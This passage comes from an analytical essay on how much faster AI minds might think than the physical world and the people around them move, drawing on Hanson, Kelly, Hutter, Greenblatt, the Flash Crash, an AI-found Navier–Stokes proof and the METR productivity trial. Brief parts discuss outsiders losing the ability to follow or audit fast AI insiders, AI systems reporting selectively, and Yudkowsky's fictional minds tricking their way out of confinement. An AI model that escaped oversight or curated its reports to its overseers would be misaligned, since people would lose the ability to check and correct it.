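Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expected zoning, regulation, natural resources and many other bottlenecks to prevent it, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and noted in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that growth had twice jumped by a factor of more than fifty. Caplan thought monthly doubling was different because it would require overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks" rather than one set. A reader of Overcoming Bias made a similar point by imagining a factory that copies itself whenever a human pushes a button. The number of factories would soon depend on the number of humans available to push buttons.

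If Caplan is right, the fast ems' world is even more stable. If the economy doubles every 15 years, an em running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 15,000 subjective years for each doubling. But the era would no longer be short, since ten doublings would take 150 calendar years. Ems would also have less reason to run so fast.

Stability is less likely if growth keeps accelerating. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the hypothesis, which it traces to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, that from the beginning of farming until the 20th century the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. Suppose the em economy followed this rule in steps, so that its growth rate doubled each time its output did. Successive doublings would take a month, half a month, a quarter of a month, and so on. An em at a constant 1,000 times human speed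 would see doublings take 83 years, then 42, 21 and 10, and the whole series would end within 167 subjective years. To keep a full career inside each doubling, ems would have to double their speed each time, which would halve the distance at which they could meet. After ten doublings, that distance would shrink from 15 kilometres to 15 metres.

Hanson's picture of history as a few long periods of steady growth avoids this, and growth since 1950 fits it well, but a few periods are not many to generalise from. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that 120 years of roughly constant growth cannot rule out another increase in the growth rate. Steady growth within an em era could not rule one out either. Hanson suggested in 2012 that growth might limit itself, because an economy cannot grow faster than its members can adapt. This is some reason to expect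 a ceiling, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is or whether growth would be steady on the way there.

### What survives without emulation

Hanson expected ems within about a century and ordinary AI in two to four centuries. Instead, machine learning has produced systems that do a growing share of AI research, and nobody has emulated a human brain. An early review on Slate Star Codex criticized Hanson for relying on informal conversations with AI experts and setting aside surveys in which researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years. A reader later commented under the post about fast researchers that it "has aged badly".

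Hanson became more confident for a time. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, published on Overcoming Bias, he put the chance that his book would prove a useful guide at 80 percent. He argued that ems, even if they arrived late, could take back many jobs from other software because they would run on the same hardware. He thought mental work was too varied for any single kind of software to take over all of it quickly, and he called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to invent a general system far better than everything else. No team has such a lead today, since several companies have models of similar ability. But those models are much more general than the slowly accumulating specialised tools he expected, which leaves less work for ems to take back.

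Hanson's growth argument applies even if the machines aren't copies of brains. In IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that it was enough for them to do most important mental tasks as well as humans. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he still expected the economy to start doubling every few months or faster within the next few centuries. The argument does require machines to replace nearly all human workers, including those who do physical work, because the remaining humans would otherwise limit how fast the economy could grow.

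The conversion between clocks and the limit set by the speed of light apply to any mind, but the economics of speed applies less well to language models. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a company can't make the model think 1,000 times as fast just by renting 1,000 times as many chips. Running more copies is much easier, but copies don't make the world any more stable for each other.

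Hanson's reason for choosing a high speed is the part of his scenario that depends most on emulation. Ems inherit human minds, which learn a trade over decades and then grow inflexible. An AI company can train one model, run as many copies as it likes, and replace them all when the next model is ready. It doesn't need to fit a century-long career into one doubling of the economy, so it will choose a speed that suits its customers and its budget. The strongest models currently run at about 10 times the human rate, by the rough measure of tokens per second. If the economy doubled every month, such a model would do only ten months' thinking per doubling. Relative to the model's thinking speed, the economy would be growing 18 times as fast as today's economy grows relative to ours.

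## What would fast minds see if the physical world did not speed up?

Most of Hanson's ems work in virtual offices, which can run as fast as they do. Minds that do research also depend on laboratories, factories, training runs and people, which don't speed up when the researcher thinks faster. At a speed factor of 1,000, an hour's wait for any of them feels like six weeks.

### The world in slow motion

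The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch explains this difference in speed to newcomers with a slow-motion film of a train pulling into a station, where the people hardly seem to move. He then asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world thinking and acting ten million times as fast as humans for a year. To those systems, people would be almost stationary, like plants or rocks. Critch estimated that he had tried the comparison on about 30 people and shown half of them the film. He thought those who saw it spent longer coming up with their own ideas about how things could go wrong.

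The figure of ten million comes from dividing the roughly one billion cycles a computer chip completes each second by the roughly one hundred times a brain cell can fire in that time. Some readers objected that each step of a mind's thinking takes a huge number of chip cycles, all of which give off heat. One pointed out that good image-recognition programs struggle to process even 60 pictures a second. The same reader considered a hundredfold speedup plausible and thought Critch's argument would mostly still hold at that speed. Another reader calculated from the film's frame rates that it slows life down only about 26 times, which is less than three times the speed factor of today's strongest models (about 10).

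The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), imagined a mind running at 10,000 times human speed that watches a friend's dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which would seem to such a mind like about an hour and a quarter. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggested that such a mind might cope by being very small, like the robot bodies of Hanson's fast ems, or by living in a virtual world.

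A fast mind using ordinary machines couldn't act as quickly as it observes. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that moved 100 times as fast would need at least 10,000 times the energy. An AI that took over an existing drone would be limited by its motors. But a fast mind could talk to thousands of people at once, consider every sentence from several angles without an audible pause, and hire people for any job that needs hands. One reader compared the fast mind's opponents to a company that can work only four days a year, roughly the effect of a hundredfold difference in speed. The company's rivals would wait just as long for deliveries, but they would have far more time to plan what to order.

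### Can thought hurry an experiment?

Kelly believed that waits of this kind rule out a sudden transformation. In *Thinkism*, published in The Technium in 2008, he imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and answered that "not much" would happen the next day. He was responding to a scenario in which the AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, receives the proteins by courier two days later, and has them mixed into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones. He called the belief behind this scenario, that intelligence alone can solve problems, "thinkism".

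Kelly's examples come from biology and physics. Nobody, however clever, could work out how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking harder won't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run quickly, but somebody has to check it against real cells, and real cells run at their usual speed. Kelly agreed that AI would speed up science but denied that the results would be instant.

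The scenario he attacked already includes a wait. For a mind running at ten million times human speed, waiting two days for the courier would feel like 55,000 years. The dispute is therefore about how many waits a discovery needs and how long each must be.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, suggests running experiments faster, learning more from each one, running many at once, and choosing better ones. Drug laboratories already run many at once, and one robotic system tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. *Think Twice* proposes speeding up experiments by making them smaller, for example by dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

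Some of these methods have limits. The time an object takes to fall is proportional to the square root of the height, so replacing the 56-metre tower with a chamber one millimetre high makes the drop 56,000 times shorter but only about 240 times faster. Running experiments in parallel, like running more copies of a researcher, doesn't shorten a chain in which each step depends on the one before. Choosing experiments well is more powerful because it can shorten the chain. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand.

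History offers some support for this. People had lenses for about two thousand years before anyone built a microscope, and the Greeks and Romans apparently could have made a hot-air balloon if they had thought of it. *Think Twice* also estimates that innovation ran three or four times as fast during the Second World War, although physical processes ran no faster. That estimate is probably too high, since its list of wartime inventions includes radar and the jet engine, both well under way by 1939.

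Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* takes the argument to an extreme. A civilisation of very clever humans receives one picture of an outside world every ten years, and by the third picture its physicists have a fairly good theory of how things move there. Much later the humans trick their way out, which takes three days for the outsiders and half a billion years for the humans, a speed factor of about 60 billion. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein fell far short of making full use of his data. He thinks a superintelligence would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a film of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its favourite theory. It can take more data to tell whether a theory is true than to think of it. Even in the story, the humans read the outsiders' physics papers and need a stranger to mix some vials for them.

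Protein folding, the first step in the scenario that Kelly rejected, has since provided evidence for both sides. In 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold could quickly predict many protein shapes that might have taken a laboratory months or years to determine. But AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over the previous five decades. A reader of *Think Twice* expected the slowest parts of civilisation to become a greater constraint as the rest sped up, and gave particle accelerators as the best current example.

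Reed (2026) makes a newer version of Kelly's argument, about skill, in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the practice has to come from dealing with the real world, one event after another. Programmers leave a record of their work in their code, but nobody has a comparable record of how to close a funding round. A simulation can't provide the practice either, because it would have to include the unknown preferences of everyone involved. Reed spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game, and finds that his plans stop matching the game within about five minutes.

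He therefore expects AI researchers sealed in a data centre to improve at their own tests without becoming much better at most other things. He makes an exception for coding, which is a large part of AI research. His argument is compatible with very fast progress in AI research that leaves other fields behind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a narrow acceleration.

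### A fixed wait in every doubling

Even a short fixed delay can make insiders and outsiders disagree about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of speed takes two years of thinking, as in the Moore's law example, plus a fixed month to build the new hardware. At a speed factor of *s*, a doubling takes 24/*s* + 1 months for outsiders and 24 + *s* months for insiders.

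| Doubling | Speed factor | Outsider's clock | Insider's clock | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 25 months | 25 months | 4% |
| 2nd | 2 | 13 months | 26 months | 8% |
| 3rd | 4 | 7 months | 28 months | 14% |
| 4th | 8 | 4 months | 32 months | 25% |
| 5th | 16 | 2.5 months | 40 months | 40% |
| 8th | 128 | 1.2 months | 12.7 years | 84% |
| 11th | 1,024 | 1.02 months | 87 years | 98% |

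Outsiders see the doubling time fall quickly and then level off at one month. Since no doubling can take less than that, Ord's theorem rules out a singularity, but speed still ends up growing about 4,000-fold a year. Insiders see progress stall. Their eleventh doubling takes 87 years, 85 of which they spend waiting. The first eleven doublings take less than five calendar years in total, but insiders experience them as 193 years.

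At a speed factor of 24, a doubling takes a month of thinking and a month of waiting, so even infinitely fast thought would only halve the total time. If the wait were a day instead of a month, thinking and waiting would take equal time at a speed factor of about 730.

Insiders would experience this stall only if they kept thinking during every wait. A language model typically generates nothing after calling a tool until the tool returns. If the insiders paused in the same way, they would count two years of thinking per doubling and see steady progress, with the date jumping forward by a month each time. They could also use the waits to prepare the next doubling. Each doubling would then take as much calendar time as the longer of the thinking and the wait, instead of their sum, but still never less than a month.

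### Slow corporations

Nobody has yet seen a research company whose staff all think 50 times as fast as people. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how badly a company would do if its staff were 50 times slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

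| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

We can also think of these as three workforces that spend the same calendar year working at about 1/50, 1 and 50 times normal speed. AutomatedCorp does 50 years of thinking in that year, but it can't complete a training run that takes five calendar years.

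Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress within a tenth of its year. AutomatedCorp is a similar step up from NormalCorp, so he expects a similar gain. That would make progress at least 10 times as fast, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks fast AI researchers would barely speed up progress has to explain why SlowCorp would do so much worse than NormalCorp.

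The comparison already partly accounts for the difference between slowing down and speeding up. Because extra staff bring diminishing returns, AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's workforce, while SlowCorp's is only cut to a fifth of NormalCorp's. Greenblatt also accepts that people work badly in a single week because they need time to get started, and that losing the few best researchers might hurt more than gaining many of them would help.

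Greenblatt considers a further objection: if AI companies have already balanced researchers against chips, extra labour might add little. He compares this to growing wheat with land and water. With a hundredth of the water the harvest would collapse, but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much. The computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years, so he sees no reason to think that today's balance is special.

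One reader thought the comparison was unfair to SlowCorp, which has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week to use them, less time than an ordinary training run takes. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have automated more of its experiments and learned to finish a training run in a day. SlowCorp's imagined failure therefore comes partly from the shock of a sudden change, and AutomatedCorp would have plenty of time to adapt to its own change.

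Another objection was that progress depends on experiments on models close in size to the largest ones, because ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones. Thinking faster doesn't provide more of these experiments. One reply was that AutomatedCorp could build smaller models, which would let it run many experiments near full size. Those models would use about a thousand times less training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of progress in algorithms.

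Fixed waits create a simpler asymmetry. Suppose the companies differ only in how fast their staff think, and SlowCorp takes ten times as long as NormalCorp to make the same progress. If all the time not spent thinking goes on waits that nobody can shorten, thinking must take up about 18 percent of NormalCorp's time, because 50 × 0.18 + 0.82 is roughly 10. AutomatedCorp cuts that 18 percent to almost nothing but still has to wait through the other 82 percent, so it is only about 1.2 times as fast as NormalCorp. For it to be 20 times as fast, thinking would have to take up 97 percent of NormalCorp's time.

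Greenblatt's general answer to such claims is to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do. They could also argue that faster researchers wouldn't help them much, and he sees no reason to trust the argument more when we make it. But in the calculation above, the aliens would spend 92 percent of their time thinking, and we would spend 18 percent. A company can measure that share to see whether it resembles the aliens. The measurement wouldn't settle how much faster researchers would help, because they might redesign their work to involve less waiting. Greenblatt agrees that experiments could show whether his comparison holds.

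*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds progress back however many researchers there are. The estimate was 2.58 when Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, but about zero when they counted the number of near-full-size experiments that computing power could run. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

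These results rest on only 27 annual observations and some rough assumptions. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. The two figures may not be comparable, but the second estimate of elasticity could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power to see what each adds, and using AI labour to make the test cheaper.

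### How long are the waits in AI development?

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives rough figures for the delays in making better AI. The table converts them into subjective time, taking "days" as three days, "many months" as nine months and "years" as three years.

| Step | Wait by the clock | At 10 times human speed | At 50 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
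| Fine-tuning an existing model | Days or longer | 1 month | 5 months | 8 years |
| Training a new leading model | About 3 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years | 250 years |
| Producing a stock of new chips | Many months | 7.5 years | 38 years | 750 years |
| Building a chip factory | Years | 30 years | 150 years | 3,000 years |

The length of a training run is partly a choice. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, a company could train an equally capable model in nine days, or spend the same three months on a better one. Using more chips also shortens a run, up to a point. Ten times as many chips don't make it ten times as fast, because each training step builds on the last and the chips have to exchange results. Developers can avoid a full run by fine-tuning a model they already have. Experiments are easier to shorten because researchers can make them smaller, as long as the results still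 hold for large models.

Chip production is harder to speed up. Fast minds could do the design work quickly, but manufacturers need months to fit a new technology into their factories and many more to produce chips in quantity. Each chip has to go through its manufacturing steps in order, so a second production line doubles output but doesn't deliver the first chip any sooner. New factories take longest, and building them faster would probably require robots as well as better planning. Forethought expects developers to start with the improvements that have the shortest delays, move on to slower ones as those run out, and look for ways to shorten the delays.

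The effect of a delay also depends on where it falls. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a fixed lag of a few years between AI research effort and technological progress would postpone a period of very rapid progress but not prevent it. This applies to a one-time lag, such as the time before a finished invention reaches the market. A lag within the loop of AI developing better AI delays progress more, because every new generation has to wait through it again.

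Forethought thinks progress could in theory become about 100 times as fast as in early 2025. Effective training compute would then double every day or so instead of every three months. An insider with a speed factor of 1,000 would experience about 2.7 years between doublings, about 11 times as long as human researchers waited in 2025.

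## What would people at ordinary human speed see?

If training compute doubled every day, a person who slept for eight hours would miss a third of a doubling. Hutter expected people at ordinary speed to lose track of an intelligence explosion completely. In his scenario, the insiders design their own computers and the factory machines that build them. Humans soon have little to contribute and can only watch a "massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter".

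In an inward explosion, the amount of matter stays fixed, and the insiders rebuild it into ever better computers until no other arrangement of it could compute more. Hutter calls matter in this final state computronium. At first, outsiders can record what the insiders do and play it back in slow motion. Later their recorders are too slow, and they can take only coarse measurements, such as the total heat given off. Soon the two sides can no longer hold an intelligent conversation. To outsiders, the process looks more like a black hole seen from a safe distance than like a society.

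In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers, without improving the computers themselves. Outsiders then have to compete for resources with cleverer rivals. Hutter thought the outsiders could probably do nothing but flee, and that the expansion, limited only by the speed of light, would eventually catch them. The computer industry currently does some of both, making more computers and faster ones.

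Brain implants would help people keep up only for a while, because only the artificial part of such a mind could keep growing. In Hutter's view, anyone who did keep up would therefore gradually become an insider.

### Falling behind the recording

The lag in these slow-motion records would grow quickly. In the stepwise Moore's law example, the insiders complete their first 20 years of thinking within four calendar years. Suppose someone watches continuously from the first day, with the record slowed so that the insiders appear to run at human speed. After four years, this viewer is seeing events from the end of year three. After 20 years, the viewer has reached the tenth doubling and is 16 years behind.

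Outsiders could do better by dividing up the recording, skipping the dull parts and using software to search it. A thousand viewers could each watch a different day, although none would see everything that happened.

Hutter's point about recorders applies mainly to instruments outside the computer. A camera that takes 1,000 pictures a second would record a mind with a speed factor of a million only once every 17 minutes of the mind's own time. But the computer that runs the insiders could also log what they do, and the log would speed up along with them. People would then need enough storage, and insiders or operators willing to keep the log honestly.

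### Would the activity look like noise?

Hutter supports his conclusion with an argument from information theory. Insiders have good reason to compress their data, since compression saves memory and brings out regularities. A perfectly compressed message has no pattern left, so it is indistinguishable from random noise. A society that compressed everything might therefore look increasingly like noise as it became more intelligent.

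This assumes the outsider has no decoder. A zip file of a novel looks much like a string of random digits, but anyone with the right program can turn it back into the novel. Insiders need decoders too, because they have to unpack a message before acting on it. Insiders are also unlikely to compress everything perfectly. No program can find the shortest description of every message, good compression takes time, and messages sent over unreliable connections need some repetition so the receiver can correct errors.

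Outsiders who couldn't decode what they saw might still be able to tell that it wasn't just noise. Nobody can read Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but scholars can tell that it is writing, and they understand its numbers well enough to see that many of the tablets are accounts.

Hutter adds that too much information can amount to none. A library of every possible book contains no information, because finding a particular book in it takes as much work as writing the book. The same would be true of a society that produced every possible text, but not of one that chose which texts to produce, because its choices would inform readers.

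Hutter grants that heat remains measurable whatever the data look like, but it is a much better guide to an outward explosion than to an inward one. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts gives off about 100 megawatts of heat, whatever its chips compute. In an outward explosion, the use of power, land and materials would grow, and outsiders could track that growth, though official statistics arrive late. In an inward explosion, the chips could become 1,000 times as efficient while the heat stayed the same.

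The insiders' products are better evidence, although Hutter doubted that outsiders could still connect what they saw with intelligence. Outsiders could run a familiar program on a computer the insiders had designed and time it. They could also test a medicine or a prediction without understanding the discussion that led to it.

Hutter allows that insiders might also explain themselves at a pace people can follow, but points out that a human brain can take in only a limited amount of information. If one person spends all day reading reports from a mind with a speed factor of 1,000, the reports can cover at most about a thousandth of its thinking word for word. The reader would have to trust the mind to choose what to report, or find some way to check.

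The further the insiders' thinking is above people's own, the less of a slow replay people would understand. Hutter doubted that intelligence has an upper limit that humans are already close to, but he granted that if it does, outsiders could follow a recording and might even find the explosion more interesting than the insiders would. But people can learn a good deal even from minds well above their level. Grandmasters study the games of chess programs that play far better than any human, partly by using the programs to see what would have happened after a different move.

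The noise argument is strongest when the explosion is inward and sealed, so that the insiders export nothing, explain nothing and don't share the decoder. Hutter's claim that insiders would notice nothing also depended on a sealed world.

### Price swings too fast to see

Some stock market activity is already too fast for people to follow, and outsiders have replayed it in slow motion. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5 percent in a few minutes and recovered most of that loss within half an hour. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

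The official explanation, quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume. The program's own selling raised the volume, so it sold faster. Other programs then passed the contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period, but their total holdings changed by only about 200.

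People watching the 2010 flash crash saw out-of-date prices. ForexLive (2010) reported that, for more than five minutes, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities arrived at least 5 to 20 seconds late. Nobody could have worked out what was happening and stepped in. But the futures exchange's automatic rule for sudden falls paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover soon afterwards. People can intervene in events that are too fast for them if they decide in advance what should trigger the intervention.

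Investigators then reconstructed the day from data on more than 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities on each exchange in each millisecond (Euromoney's *FX comment*, 2010). The US securities and futures regulators published preliminary findings after 12 days and a final report on 1 October, 148 days after the crash (SEC, 2010). That delay was about 7,000 times as long as the half hour they were explaining.

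There had also been thousands of much shorter events. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) identified 18,520 cases in millisecond price records where a share price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. The Register (2013), reporting on the published study, gives the period as January 2006 to February 2011, or about 14 cases per trading day. Two examples lasted 25 milliseconds each, while a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

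According to Quartz's *What if someone told you the stock market crashed and spiked*, the first of these events happened six years before anyone described them as a group, and regulators were not tracking them.

Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a standard statistical pattern, but that the pattern broke down when they included shorter events. They concluded that at timescales shorter than human reaction time, the market enters an "all-machine phase" in which many programs crowd into the same few strategies and push the price in the same direction.

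Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, give a simpler explanation. They counted events of the same kind in 100 heavily traded US stocks and found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, with a third of the 2021 events on a single day. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen just before an event, and the largest price jumps came with little trading. This suggests that standing orders had briefly become scarce, so that one new order, whether from a person or a program, could move the price a long way.

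Outsiders with good records could therefore count these events exactly and still disagree about what caused them. The trading programs were also an easy case, because the people who studied the recordings were much more intelligent than the programs, though slower. Johnson and colleagues note that a program that must act within a fraction of a second has to be fairly simple.

### Checking a proof without following the search

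AI systems have now produced mathematics that is too extensive for people to follow and beyond what people had managed themselves. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set AI agents to work on this and other famous problems on 1 September. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents had proved that a fluid starting from rest under a smooth outside force can break down in this way.

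Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, or about 100 agent-years in total. They sent 2.7 million messages, or eight to nine a second, and produced about 130 billion tokens. One person reading eight hours a day, at the pace Epoch AI assumes for human thinking, would need about 1,500 years to read all of those tokens.

If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, each produced about 41 tokens a second, only five times the human rate. One person would need 54 working days to read everything that one agent wrote. People couldn't follow the search mainly because there were so many agents, whereas Hutter had expected speed to be the obstacle. OpenAI's own staff steered the search with summaries. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents, and passed these on to the other groups.

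Outsiders didn't need to follow any of this to check the result, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes many trial divisions, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. OpenAI published its proof in ordinary mathematical writing and in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program at the core of Lean checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the steps or how quickly. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result even though the public had no access to the model that found it.

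People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted proved. For example, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a breakdown under an outside force counts as a solution to the prize problem. It does, because the official problem includes a version with such a force. A mathematician can settle a question like this by reading only the statement.

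Writing a proof that a computer can check used to take people so long that they rarely did it. John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) describes the work as "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released, took 17 hours to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into this form and check it. The proof came from a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model.

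Few other products of an intelligence explosion would be as easy to test as a proof that software can check. A new drug needs trials on patients, and an economic policy may take years to show its effects. Even a proof checker doesn't show how the agents found the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI tools, including Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule this out. Outsiders can check the theorem themselves,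 but they have to rely on OpenAI to know whether the pair's work contributed to it.

Understanding a proof can take much longer than checking it. On 15 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a breakthrough, a proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down under an outside force. A timeline on the website The Dreamers dates the Lean check to 22 August. But Scientific American reports that the AI systems' English explanation was barely readable, so the two began to work through the proof step by step and rewrite it for other mathematicians. They hastily published a version on 8 September, 17 days after the Lean check. Other readers would presumably need longer, since Buckmaster and Alpöge were specialists who had guided the work from the start.

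People can understand a result in outline much sooner than they can understand it in full. OpenAI describes the Navier–Stokes solution as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks. Most readers can picture that in a minute, but it wouldn't help them find the next proof.

Five days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao warned of a worse outcome, in posts collected in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026). He imagined a company technically solving the problem with an enormous automated search, run out of public view, that adds almost nothing to mathematics. OpenAI did publish a readable proof, but a finished proof usually leaves out the failed attempts, from which mathematicians learn why a problem is hard and which methods might work elsewhere.

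### Why steady progress can look like a jump

A company's steady internal progress can look like a series of jumps to the public, because outsiders see only what the company releases. Suppose its models double in efficiency every 4.5 months. If it releases a new one every six weeks, the public sees a gain of about 26 percent each time. If it releases one a year, the public sees no change for a year and then a sixfold gain. A company that began to release models less often would seem to make larger leaps, even if its internal pace had not changed.

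For example, until January 2016, the best Go programs known to the public needed a head start of several stones against professional players, and many experts thought an even match was about a decade away. DeepMind then revealed that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match the previous October. Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, judged AlphaGo by those games and predicted that he would beat it 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1 in March.

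Lee may well have been right about the program that played in October, but AlphaGo had kept improving. DeepMind later rated the March version 595 Elo points above the October one, or odds of about 30 to 1 in a game between them. DeepMind's staff could test the program throughout those five months, while the public saw only two matches. Secrecy explains only part of the surprise, because DeepMind had also made a real advance by combining neural networks with search more effectively than anyone before.

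AI companies still have better models than the public can use. OpenAI describes the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, which came out about a week before the announcement, so anyone judging the company by its newest product would have underestimated it. OpenAI started training the new model on 28 August, four days before the search began, and gave the agents a version with more training partway through.

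Money widens this gap, because few outsiders could afford to find out what 10,000 agents can do together, even with a model anyone can use. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

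A delay of fixed length also hides more as growth speeds up. The table supposes that the public is always three months behind.

| Doubling time inside the company | Internal model's lead over the public one |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 4.5 months | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 2 weeks | 90 times |

An outsider who looked only at dates would see the same three-month gap in every row. If the company stopped releasing its best models, perhaps because they were dangerous or because it wanted them for its own research, public progress would seem to level off just as progress inside the company was speeding up.

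Outsiders fill such gaps with rumours, which can be badly wrong. Even OpenAI, one of the best-informed companies in the field, misjudged what people elsewhere had achieved. It began the search that solved Navier–Stokes after hearing that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, of which Navier–Stokes is one. By OpenAI's account, it later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had solved the Euler problem with an outside force, a problem that is not on the prize list.

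## How well do people judge the acceleration of their own work?

Employees of AI companies know their own models first-hand, but that isn't enough to tell them how much the models speed up their work. Measuring a speed-up means comparing the time a job took with the time it would have taken without AI, and nobody experiences both. Unlike the inhabitants of Hutter's sealed world, who have no outside clock, employees can time the job they did, but they can only imagine how long it would have taken without AI.

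### A trial in which AI slowed people down

The evaluation organisation METR made the missing comparison in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models of early 2025.

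Before the coin flips, the developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the study, they estimated how much AI had helped. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
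| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A task that took 100 minutes by hand took about 119 with AI, but the developers thought it took 80. The confidence interval for the increase in time was wide, from 2 to 39 percent. Even if the increase was only 2 percent, the developers' belief that AI cut the time by 20 percent would be wrong by 22 percentage points.

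The developers themselves recorded how long they worked on each task, so their own records contradicted their overall impression. They would have had little chance to notice the mismatch in everyday work. They do each task only once, and the tasks take anywhere from minutes to hours, so an extra 23 minutes on a two-hour job is easy to miss.
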